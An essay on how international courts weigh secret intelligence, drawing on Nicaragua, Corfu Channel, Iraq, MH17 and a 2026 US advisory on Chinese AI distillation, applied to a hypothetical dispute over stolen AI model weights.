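Nicaragua called David MacMichael, a former CIA officer, as a witness. He testified that American intelligence had detected no arms going from Nicaragua to El Salvador while he worked at the CIA, from March 1981 to April 1983, and that it would have detected any significant traffic. When the judges questioned him, he conceded that there was credible evidence of shipments in late 1980 and early 1981, and reluctantly added that he thought the Nicaraguan government had been involved.

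The Court distinguished what MacMichael knew from what he believed. It used his evidence that the agency had detected nothing, because he had been in a position to know, but gave little weight to his views on the period after he left. In its view, a witness's opinion that something probably happened can help a court when combined with other material, but "is not proof in itself".

An intelligence assessment is also an opinion about what probably happened. A claimant could argue that it deserves more weight than one witness's opinion because a team of analysts has compared many sources. That may well be true, but judges can't tell how good the sources are if nobody will describe them.

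The Court found that arms had passed through Nicaragua intermittently until early 1981. It relied heavily on Nicaragua's own behaviour. According to the record of a meeting in August 1981, an American official said that Nicaragua had halted the flow that March, and the Nicaraguans did not contradict him. Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua's leader, had also reportedly said that his government stopped use of an airstrip around that time. The judges thought the speed of this response strongly indicated that someone had been using the airstrip for arms.

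They were not satisfied that any significant traffic continued after early 1981, or that the government was responsible for it in either period.

### Why the Court did not blame the government

The Court repeated its rule from *Corfu Channel* that control over territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there. It then considered who else had failed to stop the arms.

The United States had been watching the region by air, sea and land, yet evidence of arms shipments after early 1981 remained very weak. The judges thought that either the traffic was smaller than the United States alleged, or it continued without the Nicaraguan government's knowledge and against its will. Nicaragua could have missed arms that El Salvador and the United States also failed to find. Some of the arms supposedly passed through Honduras, which nobody suspected of helping the rebels. The Court thought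 it unreasonable to demand more diligence from Nicaragua than those three countries had achieved together.

The neighbouring countries had roughly the same means as Nicaragua, and only the United States was much better equipped. Nicaragua's foreign minister had also said that his country could not patrol its 530-kilometre border with Honduras, much of which was mountain or jungle.

American secrecy further weakened the case. At the August 1981 meeting, Ortega asked for reports on the arms flow so that Nicaragua could control it. Thomas Enders, the American official, refused because sharing them would compromise sources. The International Court of Justice concluded that it could not assess "the reality or cogency" of evidence that the United States would not disclose. It added that if the evidence existed, the United States could have been expected to use it to intercept the arms, for instance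 by arranging strong border patrols.

That last argument is not entirely convincing. An agency may know that arms are crossing a border without knowing where, or may let a shipment through to protect an informant. Still, if a claimant says its spies watched thieves enter a developer's network, the respondent will probably ask why the claimant neither stopped them nor told anyone.

The Court's treatment of the earlier period is also open to criticism. A government that could quickly close an airstrip must at least have been able to find it, and Nicaragua's own witness thought the government was involved. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, and in a 2012 article in the *American Journal of International Law* he argued that Nicaragua had deceived the Court. If he was right, a claimant with accurate intelligence can still lose because it won't show the judges enough of it.

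### States that cannot see an intrusion

*Nicaragua* could help a state with few technical resources. Suppose a small country hosts a data centre where an American company keeps a copy of its model. Hackers steal the weights, and neither the company's security team nor the American agencies advising it detect the theft. The small country could argue that a court should not expect its two or three government specialists to have detected it.

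This defence would be less useful to the United States, which has some of the best detection capabilities in the world. It could still say that its agencies had looked and found nothing, which would be some evidence that the theft was very hard to detect.

The argument also applies better to the theft than to the weakness that made it possible. A server with a poorly protected password stays in one place, unlike arms smugglers, who move and hide, and even a poor country can require the company to pay for an outside inspection. If another state warned the government and gave it enough detail to find the intruders, the government could no longer rely on its own inability to spot them.

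### A public claim about what Beijing knew

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They did so in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The NSA collects foreign communications, and CISA is the US civilian agency for cybersecurity.

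The advisory is about distillation (training on another model's answers), not stolen weights. It matters here because governments rarely make such a specific public claim about what another government knew about its AI companies' conduct.

The agencies describe what the companies did in some detail:

- **Companies:** DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.
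- **Accounts:** premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and "transfer stations", which are grey-market services that pass on requests and hide where they come from.
- **Methods:** sending requests through several cloud providers and resellers, switching automatically when one route was blocked, and checking the answers for signs that the American company had tampered with them.
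- **Target models:** versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, including 12 models for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot.

Even this part would need checking in court. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. By the agencies' account, R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a lawyer for DeepSeek would certainly ask about the dates. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

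The agencies offer much less support for their claim about the government. They write that the six companies extracted the data "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither statement identifies an official, a ministry or a message, or gives a reason for the conclusion.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* contrasts this caution with the detail about technique, and notes that the agencies allege awareness but not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further, reporting that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

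The two sentences also leave unclear what Beijing supposedly knew. Officials could have known that Chinese companies generally learned from American models but not known about shared subscriptions or disguised requests.

The agencies may have excellent intelligence that they can't publish. They may also have reasoned that a government that supervises its AI industry so closely must have noticed. If so, they could have made that argument in public, as Britain did about Albania's watch on the Corfu strait, so that outsiders could judge it. Beijing's interest in the success of its AI companies would be relevant but would not prove knowledge. In *Nicaragua*, the Court treated the Sandinistas' political interest in a rebel victory as a reason to examine weak evidence carefully.

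China rejected the whole accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry (Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*).

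China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

None of these replies shows what the government knew about the six companies, but other public documents show that it had heard similar allegations before. The commerce ministry had already denied that Moonshot distilled American models, in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* quotes an American document about a separate message "sent to Beijing for raising with China", though a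 court would want proof that diplomats delivered it. Neither document shows what officials knew in late 2024, when the distillation allegedly began.

News outlets widely repeated the agencies' claims. WaterISAC's notice to water utilities on September 10, 2026 summarized the advisory and gave its official number, AA26-251A. Under the Court's approach in *Nicaragua*, all this coverage counts as one source, and the three agencies may themselves have relied on the same intelligence.

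### What "likely" means

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for analytical writing, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. If the advisory used "likely" in this sense, the agencies thought there was a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the Chinese government did not know.

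Agencies adopted scales like this because people read the same words differently. In 1951 American analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Agencies also state how confident they are in an estimate, which is a separate judgment about the quality of their sources and reasoning. Suppose two agencies each think there is a 70 per cent chance that a regulator read a report about a developer's poor security. One has low confidence in its estimate because it relies on a single untested informant. The other has high confidence because it has several good sources, although they leave some doubt about whether the regulator read the report. The second estimate is less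 likely to change with new evidence, but it is still only 70 per cent. The two sentences about the Chinese government give no confidence level.

"Likely" falls short of the standard in *Corfu Channel*, where the Court required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. It could in theory satisfy a court that asked only whether something was more likely than not, but the judges would have to adopt the agency's estimate as their own without knowing whether it came from a recorded phone call or from the analysts' general view of how a foreign government works.

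A court might also count the same evidence twice. An agency assessing whether the United States knew about weak security at Anthropic would presumably have read the company's public risk report. If the claimant submitted both the assessment and the report, they would seem to support each other, even though the assessment relied partly on the report.

### Iraq's missing weapons

A more confident assessment might not solve these problems. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with *high confidence* that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations Security Council, using intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' accounts. He assured the Council that he had "solid sources".

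The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following month and found no stockpiles of these weapons. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

Powell cited four informants for his claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The most important was an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. German intelligence had not let the Americans question him directly before the war. Another was an Iraqi defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people preparing Powell's speech. Listeners in the Council chamber would have thought four witnesses supported the claim, and they had no way to find out how weak those witnesses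 were.

The intercepts were real, but the Americans misunderstood the speakers' reasons. In one recording, an Iraqi officer told another to remove "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell presented this as concealment. Kevin Woods and his colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, concluded in 2006 that the order was part of an effort to meet the UN's demands. A claimant could easily make the same mistake with an intercepted message in which a regulator tells a colleague to delete a file about a developer.

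Powell also said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed. International inspectors examined the tubes and Iraq's records, and reported in March 2003, before the invasion, that they had found no evidence of this use and that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. These outsiders got closer to the truth because they could inspect the physical evidence.

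A respondent accused on the basis of secret intelligence will probably cite the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The claimant can reply that agencies are often right, as American and British agencies were in early 2022 when they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops near the border supported that warning, so the public did not have to rely entirely on the agencies.

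### Why the MH17 evidence succeeded

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denied responsibility. A Dutch court later tried four men for murder. Ukraine's security service supplied many intercepted phone calls between the Russian-backed separatists fighting Ukraine. The defence had an obvious reason to challenge the recordings because the service worked for one side in the war.

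The District Court of The Hague accepted the recordings in November 2022, after considering them alongside other evidence. In calls recorded on the day of the crash, separatists discussed moving a Buk, a mobile launcher for anti-aircraft missiles. Data from phone masts helped show where the callers were, and photographs and videos showed a Buk travelling through the area on a truck. Investigators also recovered a bow-tie-shaped piece of metal from a crew member's body. One type of Buk warhead contains pieces of that shape. The judges concluded that the missile came from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and that the launcher had come from Russia.

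An American intelligence report put the launch in the same area, and the United States let Dutch officials check secret material behind it. By the trial, there was so much other evidence for the launch site that the case did not depend on trusting the report.

The court convicted three of the men in their absence. It acquitted the fourth, Oleg Pulatov, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed to firing the missile. The judges could therefore accept the recordings as genuine and still find them insufficient to convict him.

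A criminal court cannot hold a state responsible, but Australia and the Netherlands had also brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states.

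The Council is made up of government representatives, not judges, so its decision is a weaker precedent than a court judgment. Russia appealed the decision to the ICJ that September. But in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights had also held Russia responsible for shooting down the aircraft.

It is harder to corroborate what a government knew. People who lived along the route filmed the missile launcher on its truck, but officials can discuss a danger without anyone outside the room noticing. In February 2023 the MH17 investigators said there were strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the Buk. They relied partly on intercepted calls in which officials said such decisions were up to him, but they did not think they had enough evidence to prosecute.

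A claimant in a model-weights case doesn't have to prove what a president decided or convict anyone of a crime. If the claimant had a recording of a regulator discussing an inspection of a developer, the inspectors' travel records, the developer's visitor log and any emails arranging the visit could help confirm that the inspection took place. To show that the inspectors found the weakness, the claimant would still need their report or testimony from someone who had read it.

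## Using intelligence without exposing its source

Suppose the claimant's spies recorded a phone call in which an official at the respondent's AI regulator said he had read a report on the developer's weak security. The recording could be strong evidence of actual knowledge. But submitting it would also reveal to the respondent whose phone the claimant had tapped, and the official would quickly replace his phone.

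The claimant can use what it knows without playing the recording, but it usually loses some of the recording's value as evidence. It would most like to play the recording to the judges without the respondent present, but the ICJ has no procedure for that.

### What the respondent gets to see

Under Article 43 of the ICJ's Statute, each side receives a certified copy of every document the other produces. Article 46 allows the Court to close a hearing to the public, but not to the other party. Some national courts can exclude a party too. British judges, for example, can hear secret evidence in certain cases without the person it concerns, while a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents that person's interests. The ICJ has no special advocates, and few governments would accept being defended by a lawyer they could not talk to freely.

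In its first case, *The Corfu Channel Case*, one side submitted a photographic copy of an extract during the hearings, and the Court said it would accept only the original and complete document. In December 1948 the Court admitted a document that came with conditions on who could examine it. It did so because the other party consented, and it added that this set no precedent.

Two states could similarly agree on special rules for secret evidence. A respondent that expects the evidence to hurt its case has little reason to agree, unless it has secret evidence of its own to present, such as inspection reports that describe the developer's network in detail.

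Without such an agreement, the options look roughly like this, starting with the one that reveals least:

| Option | What the judges see | What the respondent sees | What the evidence loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lead to public evidence | The public evidence | The same | Nothing, if public evidence exists |
| Technical indicators | Internet addresses, file fingerprints and dates | The same | The reasons for linking them to a group or government |
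| Declassified summary | The agency's conclusion | The same | Any way to test the conclusion |
| Redacted document | The document with gaps | The same | Context, and confidence about what the gaps hide |
| Closed hearing | Whatever the claimant presents | The same, but the public sees nothing | Little, though the respondent may identify the source |
| Review by a third party | The reviewer's report | The same report | The judges' own view of the material |

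### Using the secret only as a lead

The safest approach is to keep the recording out of the case and look for public evidence of the same fact. The United Nations' criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote this approach into its Rule 70. A state could give the prosecutor information in confidence. If the prosecutor used it "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence", he or she could not disclose the information or its origin without the state's consent. The tribunal's appeals judges explained in the *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002) that the rule was meant to encourage states to share sensitive information. But if the prosecutor wanted to use the information itself as evidence, the accused had to see it first.

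A claimant that learns of a report from the call could look for a former inspector who worked on it, or for the contract under which the regulator hired outside testers. In the United States, anyone can ask most federal agencies for their records, although the law bars the intelligence agencies from answering requests by foreign governments. The claimant should ask for all the inspection reports from a given year, because asking for an unpublished report by its exact title would reveal almost as much as releasing the recording.

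In September 2018, for example, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store. The following February, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, took samples there and found particles of processed uranium. Because the inspectors had their own laboratory results, nobody had to trust Israel's sources to believe that uranium had been there.

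Evidence found this way loses no weight, since the judges can examine all of it. But unlike uranium, which leaves particles behind, a conversation may leave no trace. If the official read the report on a secure computer and told nobody else, the only evidence may be what the claimant's spies collected.

### Publishing technical indicators

Governments often publish the traces that hackers leave, so that potential victims can search for them. On August 26, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the U.S. military's Cyber National Mission Force did this in an advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*.

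The advisory names the company behind the group, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, and two units of China's Ministry of State Security that the company had business relationships with. It describes the group's scanning software, which handled over two million tasks on a single day in 2024, and lists attacks and attempted attacks from 2018 to 2026. It also gives more than 200 internet addresses, most with the dates when the group used them, along with domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files.

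The agencies write only that their information comes from "incident response and investigative techniques", which could cover almost anything. For instance, they quote a complaint that a healthcare organisation sent to the hackers' email account in 2020, but a reader can't tell whether they got it from the victim, from the email provider or by reading the hackers' mail.

In court, the traces would be the strongest part of this material. If the developer's logs showed large transfers to one of the listed addresses while the group was using it, the judges would have a reason to connect the group to the theft without trusting the NSA. The material would be much weaker evidence of the government's role. The advisory asserts the business relationships without producing a contract or a record of payment. It also reports that Chinese government staff in four places used the group's network. It bases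 this on identifying text that the users' software sent from Chinese addresses, but doesn't explain how the agencies recognised the users as government staff.

Even the traces would need checking. The agencies give one server's address as 206.19.67.207 in the text and 206.119.167.207 in a table. They date the first sighting of another address to July 2027, almost a year after the advisory came out, and they list several addresses as last seen before they were first seen. These are probably typing errors, but a respondent's lawyer could use them to challenge the reliability of the evidence. The agencies also advise organisations to vet the addresses before blocking them.

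Technical traces cannot show that an official read a report, but a list of the server addresses the hackers used can serve as notice if it is sent to the regulator. Publishing the list also has a drawback for the claimant, because the hackers can read it and move to new servers.

### A declassified summary

An agency can also release its conclusion but withhold the evidence. The United States did this in a written statement to Dutch investigators after the missile attack on flight MH17. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, American intelligence had "detected" the launch of an SA-11 missile about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne when the aircraft dropped out of contact. The United States handed over no images and, because its warning systems are secret, did not explain how it had detected the launch.

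In 2020 the judges approved a request that prosecutors ask the United States again for its satellite data, Courthouse News reported.

The American statement at least gave a time, a place and a type of missile, which investigators could compare with other evidence. A summary for the model-weights case should be as specific. Judges could check "In the first week of March, an official at the regulator discussed a report on contractors' access to the developer's servers" against the regulator's records and the inspectors' travel, but they would have nothing to compare with "The respondent was aware of the weakness." However, the respondent could also use the date to narrow its search for the source to that week's calls.

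The claimant could also describe the evidence in general terms, for instance by saying that it came from two independent sources, one with direct access. The judges still couldn't test this, and might treat it as warily as the ICJ treated Shultz's statement about Nicaragua.

### Redaction and the orders Britain withheld

A redacted document is more convincing than a summary because the judges can read the original words. But they have to trust the claimant about what it removed, and Britain's conduct in *Corfu Channel* is a good reason not to.

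Albania had complained that the British warships violated its sovereignty by sailing through the strait. In reply, Britain had to show that their passage was "innocent", meaning roughly that it did not threaten the coastal state. The commander of the *Volage* had written in a report that his crew made the most of the chance to study Albanian defences, and he referred to a document called XCU. The Court asked for this document, but Britain refused to produce it, pleading naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about it.

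In *The Corfu Channel Case*, the judges accepted that they could not know what the orders contained. They declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal to produce them that differed from those supported by the events in the strait. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and did not open fire even after two of them hit mines. The Court held by fourteen votes to two that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

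Anthony Carty, an international lawyer, later found the orders in the British archives, along with records of three months of argument about whether to produce them. He published them in *The Corfu Channel Case – And the Missing Admiralty Orders* (2004). XCU stood for "exercise Corfu". The admiral in command wrote that the ships would use the channel to test Albania's reaction to Britain's diplomatic notes. The ships were not to fire first, but they had targets selected and aircraft ready to direct a bombardment that might last an hour or more if the Albanians fired. The orders also showed that British aircraft had photographed the coast, although Britain had denied this at the UN Security Council.

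Some of the contents really were secret, including radio frequencies and a reference to an intelligence report. But the papers show that ministers and officials worried much more about losing the case. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the attorney general, thought that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages. He called withholding the material "the suppression of evidence" and said he could justify it only on the principle of "my country right or wrong".

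Officials also considered submitting the orders with the secret passages removed. These passages were very short, so Sir Eric Beckett, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, described a plan to make them look longer by enlarging the blanks. The Admiralty conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to justify withholding the orders if only the judges would see them. It saw an advantage in leaving the secret passages in, because they might "divert attention from the more dangerous political passages".

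The lord chancellor, Lord Jowitt, argued that the Court should have the orders as a matter of "pure honesty", but the prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided in January 1949 to withhold them. Beckett then told the judges that XCU could not have contained instructions for anything but a peaceful passage. Carty thinks this misled the Court.

Britain may have had less to fear than it thought. The Court already knew that the passage was partly a test of Albania's attitude and found this lawful because Albania had wrongly denied Britain's right to use the strait. But the Court did not know about the planned bombardment, and nobody can be sure how the judges would have reacted to it.

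A claimant should not conclude that the ICJ tolerates secret evidence. Britain withheld a document that *Albania* wanted, and it could defend its ships' passage by pointing to what they did. The claimant with the recording, by contrast, needs the judges to believe something they can't otherwise see, as the United States did in *Nicaragua*.

The XCU papers also give any future opponent a good argument for independent review of a government's redactions. When the government says that it has removed only secrets, the opponent can answer that Britain said much the same in 1949.

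### Closed hearings

A closed hearing keeps evidence from the newspapers and other countries' spies. This would be useful if the evidence described weaknesses that the developer had not yet repaired. It would not hide the phone tap from the respondent, because the respondent's lawyers would be in the room.

Showing secret evidence to the judges alone is also risky for the claimant. British officials doubted that XCU would stay secret even if Britain gave it only to the Court, because some of the judges came from communist countries. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may also appoint one for the case, as Albania appointed Ečer, so a document restricted to the judges could still reach someone the respondent chose.

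The ICTY went as far as any international court to accommodate a government's secrets. In 2003 prosecutors wanted Wesley Clark, the American general, to testify against Slobodan Milošević. Clark could speak only on terms that his government accepted. The judges agreed to most of them in the ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for a Witness Pursuant to Rule 70 (B)* (2003):

- two American officials could sit in court while he testified;
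- the public gallery stayed closed, and he could give some of his evidence in private session;
- the tribunal delayed the broadcast by 48 hours, so that the United States could ask for cuts;
- both sides could question him only about the contents of an agreed summary, unless the United States allowed more.

Milošević still heard the testimony and could cross-examine Clark within those limits. Most of the testimony became public, including the conversation about Mladić that the ICJ later considered in the Srebrenica case. A claimant could offer an intelligence officer as a witness on similar terms, and the judges could at least watch the officer answer questions. But the officer could refuse to explain how the agency got its information, which is what the respondent would most want to ask about.

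Conditions like these can also keep a witness out of court altogether. Prosecutors wanted Clark again in the trial of Milan Milutinović, a former president of Serbia, and others. The trial judges refused to hear him because they thought the American conditions would make the trial unfair. As the IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)* records, the appeals judges held in 2007 that they could decide this from the conditions alone, without hearing his testimony first. (The IRMCT took over the tribunal's remaining work.)

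The ICTY tried people who could go to prison, so it had to be especially careful about fairness. The ICJ might be less strict in a dispute over money between two governments. It also has less power to obtain evidence, because it cannot compel a state to produce a witness or a document.

### Letting someone else look

A third party could examine the recording and report to both sides. The ICJ may appoint experts under Article 50 of its Statute, and its Rules require the Court to send the experts' reports to the parties for comment.

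The best-documented example comes from Guyana and Suriname's dispute over their maritime boundary. Suriname had been a Dutch colony, and Guyana wanted to see old files in the Dutch foreign ministry's archives. Suriname objected, partly on grounds of national security. In *Order No. 1* (2005), the Guyana–Suriname Arbitral Tribunal refused to consider any document from a file that Guyana could not see. It also told Suriname to give Guyana the complete files behind its own evidence, except for passages that Suriname had a valid reason to remove. An independent expert who read Dutch and English would check those removals.

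Both governments accepted the arbitrators' choice, Hans van Houtte, a law professor. Suriname wanted him only to confirm that it had chosen the right documents to release, according to a later order of the Guyana–Suriname Arbitral Tribunal, but he made his own recommendations. He reported in January 2006, and both sides had a few days to comment. Suriname objected to releasing one document and disputed the relevance of others, which concerned its boundary on the side opposite Guyana. In *Order No. 5*, the arbitrators adopted his recommendations and asked Suriname to give Guyana access immediately.

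This would have defeated the plan to enlarge the blanks in XCU, since van Houtte could read the text underneath. It would help the claimant with the recording less, because van Houtte's job was to decide how much the other side should see, and the arbitrators did not rely on anything that Guyana could not read.

In the MH17 investigation, the United States let the Dutch national prosecutor for counterterrorism and intelligence check its statement about the missile launch against evidence that stayed secret. American officials briefed him and showed him classified documents, but not all the underlying data. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service reported that the secret sources he saw supported the statement. Prosecutors told the court to take into account that the check was incomplete. Opinio Juris' *MH-17 Trial* (2021) points out that this reduced the statement's weight.

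He was also a prosecutor, checking evidence that helped the prosecution. He may have been fair, but a respondent state would want a reviewer it had helped to choose. The claimant would find it harder to share secrets with that reviewer than the United States did with an official of a close ally, and even the United States granted access only as an exception.

An accused state may reject evidence that it cannot inspect, as Iran did with the IAEA. From 2005, member states gave the agency documents about alleged Iranian work on nuclear weapons, including studies on fitting a warhead to a missile. In May 2008 the agency's director general reported that much of the material had arrived only in electronic form and that the agency did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that nobody would show it the originals. In 2009 the director general acknowledged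 that the restrictions on sharing the documents were making it harder to discuss the matter with Iran in detail.

Iran's complaint was partly tactical, but a government can hardly prove that a document is a forgery without examining it. The IAEA tried to make up for this by comparing the material with information from other states and with its own findings. In 2011 it judged the information credible overall, noting that it came from more than ten member states as well as the agency's own work. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated programme of relevant activities before the end of 2003. The agency took ten years to reach that conclusion and could ask Iran for interviews and inspections, whereas a court for states would not have that much time or any inspectors.

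A reviewer of the recording could determine whether it is genuine, when it was made, how the agency knows who is speaking, and whether the official says that he read the report or only that he has it. The reviewer could also check whether anything else in the conversation suggests a different meaning. That matters because Powell's intercepts from Iraq were real and the Americans still misread them.

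The ICJ probably could not rely on the reviewer's answers if the respondent objected. The respondent would argue that the report gets around Article 43 by substituting for a document that the claimant never produced. The claimant should therefore try to agree with the respondent on the reviewer and the questions before the case starts. Arbitration would make this easier, since the parties can largely write their own rules.

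### Secrets that belong to an ally

If the recording came from an ally, the claimant probably can't use any of these methods without the ally's permission. Agencies usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on.

Judges have respected such conditions. In 2005 trial judges at the ICTY ordered NATO, the United States and other governments to hand over intercepted communications for the defence of a Yugoslav general, Dragoljub Ojdanić. NATO replied that it had no capacity to gather intelligence, so its members kept control of any such material. The appeals judges agreed in May 2006 and also ruled for the United States, according to IWPR's *Appeals Chamber Rules on Ojdanic Documents*.

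Evidence also loses weight if the government that supplied it takes no part in the case. Yugoslavia was not a party to *Corfu Channel* but let Albania submit some of its naval documents. The Court accepted them with reservations because Yugoslavia was absent, and did not decide how much weight they deserved. An ally that supplies the recording might have to send someone to answer questions about it.

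### Evidence taken without permission

In the example, the claimant's phone tap broke the respondent's law, as espionage generally does. But the ICJ has no rule that excludes unlawfully obtained evidence, and it relied on such evidence in *Corfu Channel*.

After the explosions, Albania refused to let Britain sweep the strait without its consent. Britain swept it anyway on November 12 and 13, 1946, in Operation Retail, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. It told the Court that it had to secure the mines before the minelayers or the Albanians could remove them. Britain described the sweep first as a lawful intervention to obtain evidence for an international court, and later as self-help.

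The Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force". It thought that only the most powerful states could use such a right, and that allowing it "might easily lead to perverting the administration of international justice itself". Britain's conduct was still unlawful, though Albania's failure to do its duty after the explosions made it less serious.

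Yet the Court relied on the mines cut during the sweep, two of which Britain sent to Malta for examination. It did not discuss whether to exclude the mines as evidence. Albania's remedy was the declaration that Britain had violated its sovereignty. Albania had not asked for money, because the sweep caused no damage.

This might encourage a government tempted to hack a foreign AI laboratory for evidence. It could copy emails that the laboratory's security team sent to the regulator, submit them as evidence, and accept a judgment that it should not have copied them. It might also avoid such a judgment, since states disagree about whether copying files violates sovereignty.

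But hacked emails are much easier to challenge as evidence than mines. A French naval officer watched the sweep on November 13, and experts could examine the mines afterwards. A hack has no neutral witness, so the respondent would claim that the hackers had altered the files. The claimant would also have been inside the network from which the weights disappeared, so it would have to show that it was not the thief. If its break-in had damaged the company's systems or made the theft easier, the court might order more than a declaration against it.

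Arbitrators have since been less tolerant of a party's own misconduct. In 2005 the tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* refused documents that the company had obtained by trespassing in an office building and searching the bins. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, arbitrators reportedly allowed the claimants to use government documents that unknown hackers had already put online, but excluded the confidential legal advice among them. These rulings don't bind the ICJ, but they suggest that a tribunal is more likely to admit emails leaked by someone else than emails stolen by the claimant's own agency.

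It is especially risky to collect or use the respondent's legal advice. In 2013, Australian agents seized papers from a Canberra lawyer who was working for Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The following March, the ICJ ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

Stolen material is again safest when used as a lead. If a hacked email mentions an inspection on March 3, the claimant can look for public signs of it, or ask the Court to request the regulator's report on the inspection. The judges then don't have to decide whether to trust a file that came from the claimant's hackers.

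### Whether an accuser must publish its evidence

Governments accuse one another of cyberattacks far more often than they sue. Brian Egan, the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before taking appropriate action against the state it blames. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, likewise said in 2018 that a state need not publish the information behind its accusation.

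Other governments have pressed accusers for more evidence. The UN experts' report of 2015 says that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated", and Russia and China have often complained that Western accusations are unsubstantiated. The passage is not binding and does not specify who must see the evidence. The British and American position that states need not publish their evidence probably describes current law correctly, because no treaty requires publication and governments regularly accuse each other without it.

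That position covers what a government says and does outside court. According to the UN International Law Commission's commentary, a state that retaliates based on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Mikanagi and Mačák also quote a 2019 Dutch letter to parliament, which accepts that a state may have to account for its response before the ICJ and that "it must be possible to provide evidence" in that case.

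A claimant before the ICJ has chosen to put its accusation to that test. No rule forces it to produce the recording, but it has to prove what the official knew. If the recording is its only evidence and the agency keeps it secret, the claimant will probably lose on that point.

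## When the respondent state stays silent or withholds its files

The respondent also has secret files that it will not want to produce. For example, if its regulator inspected the developer a year before the theft, the inspection report is in a government archive and would probably prove more about the state's knowledge than any intercepted phone call.

### The duty to explain

Under *The Corfu Channel Case*, a state asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply plead ignorance. But the judges attached no penalty to a poor explanation. Albania's weak answers hurt its case because Britain had already produced facts that needed answering. If a claimant has no such facts, the respondent can give a weak explanation with little harm to its case.

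A government can also explain itself without giving evidence. For example, it can write that it supervised its AI developers closely and attach no documents. The court needs its files to find out whether this is true.

### What the ICJ can demand

Under Article 49 of its Statute, the ICJ may call on the parties' official representatives to produce any document or supply any explanation, even before the hearings begin. If a party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The Court cannot search an archive or fine a government, and the Statute does not specify any consequence of the note. Britain faced no consequence when it withheld its naval orders in 1949.

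Article 49 applies only to the states in the case, so the Court cannot order a private developer to produce its security audits. It would have to ask the respondent, which might not have them. Article 34 lets the Court request information from international organisations. The European Commission receives security reports from American developers, but it could refuse such a request, and it has to protect the companies' confidential information.

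A respondent may also decline to appear. Article 53 allows the claimant to ask for a judgment in its favour, but the Court must first satisfy itself that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The United States took no part in the merits phase of *Nicaragua*, and Nicaragua still failed to prove that the United States had controlled the contras' operations.

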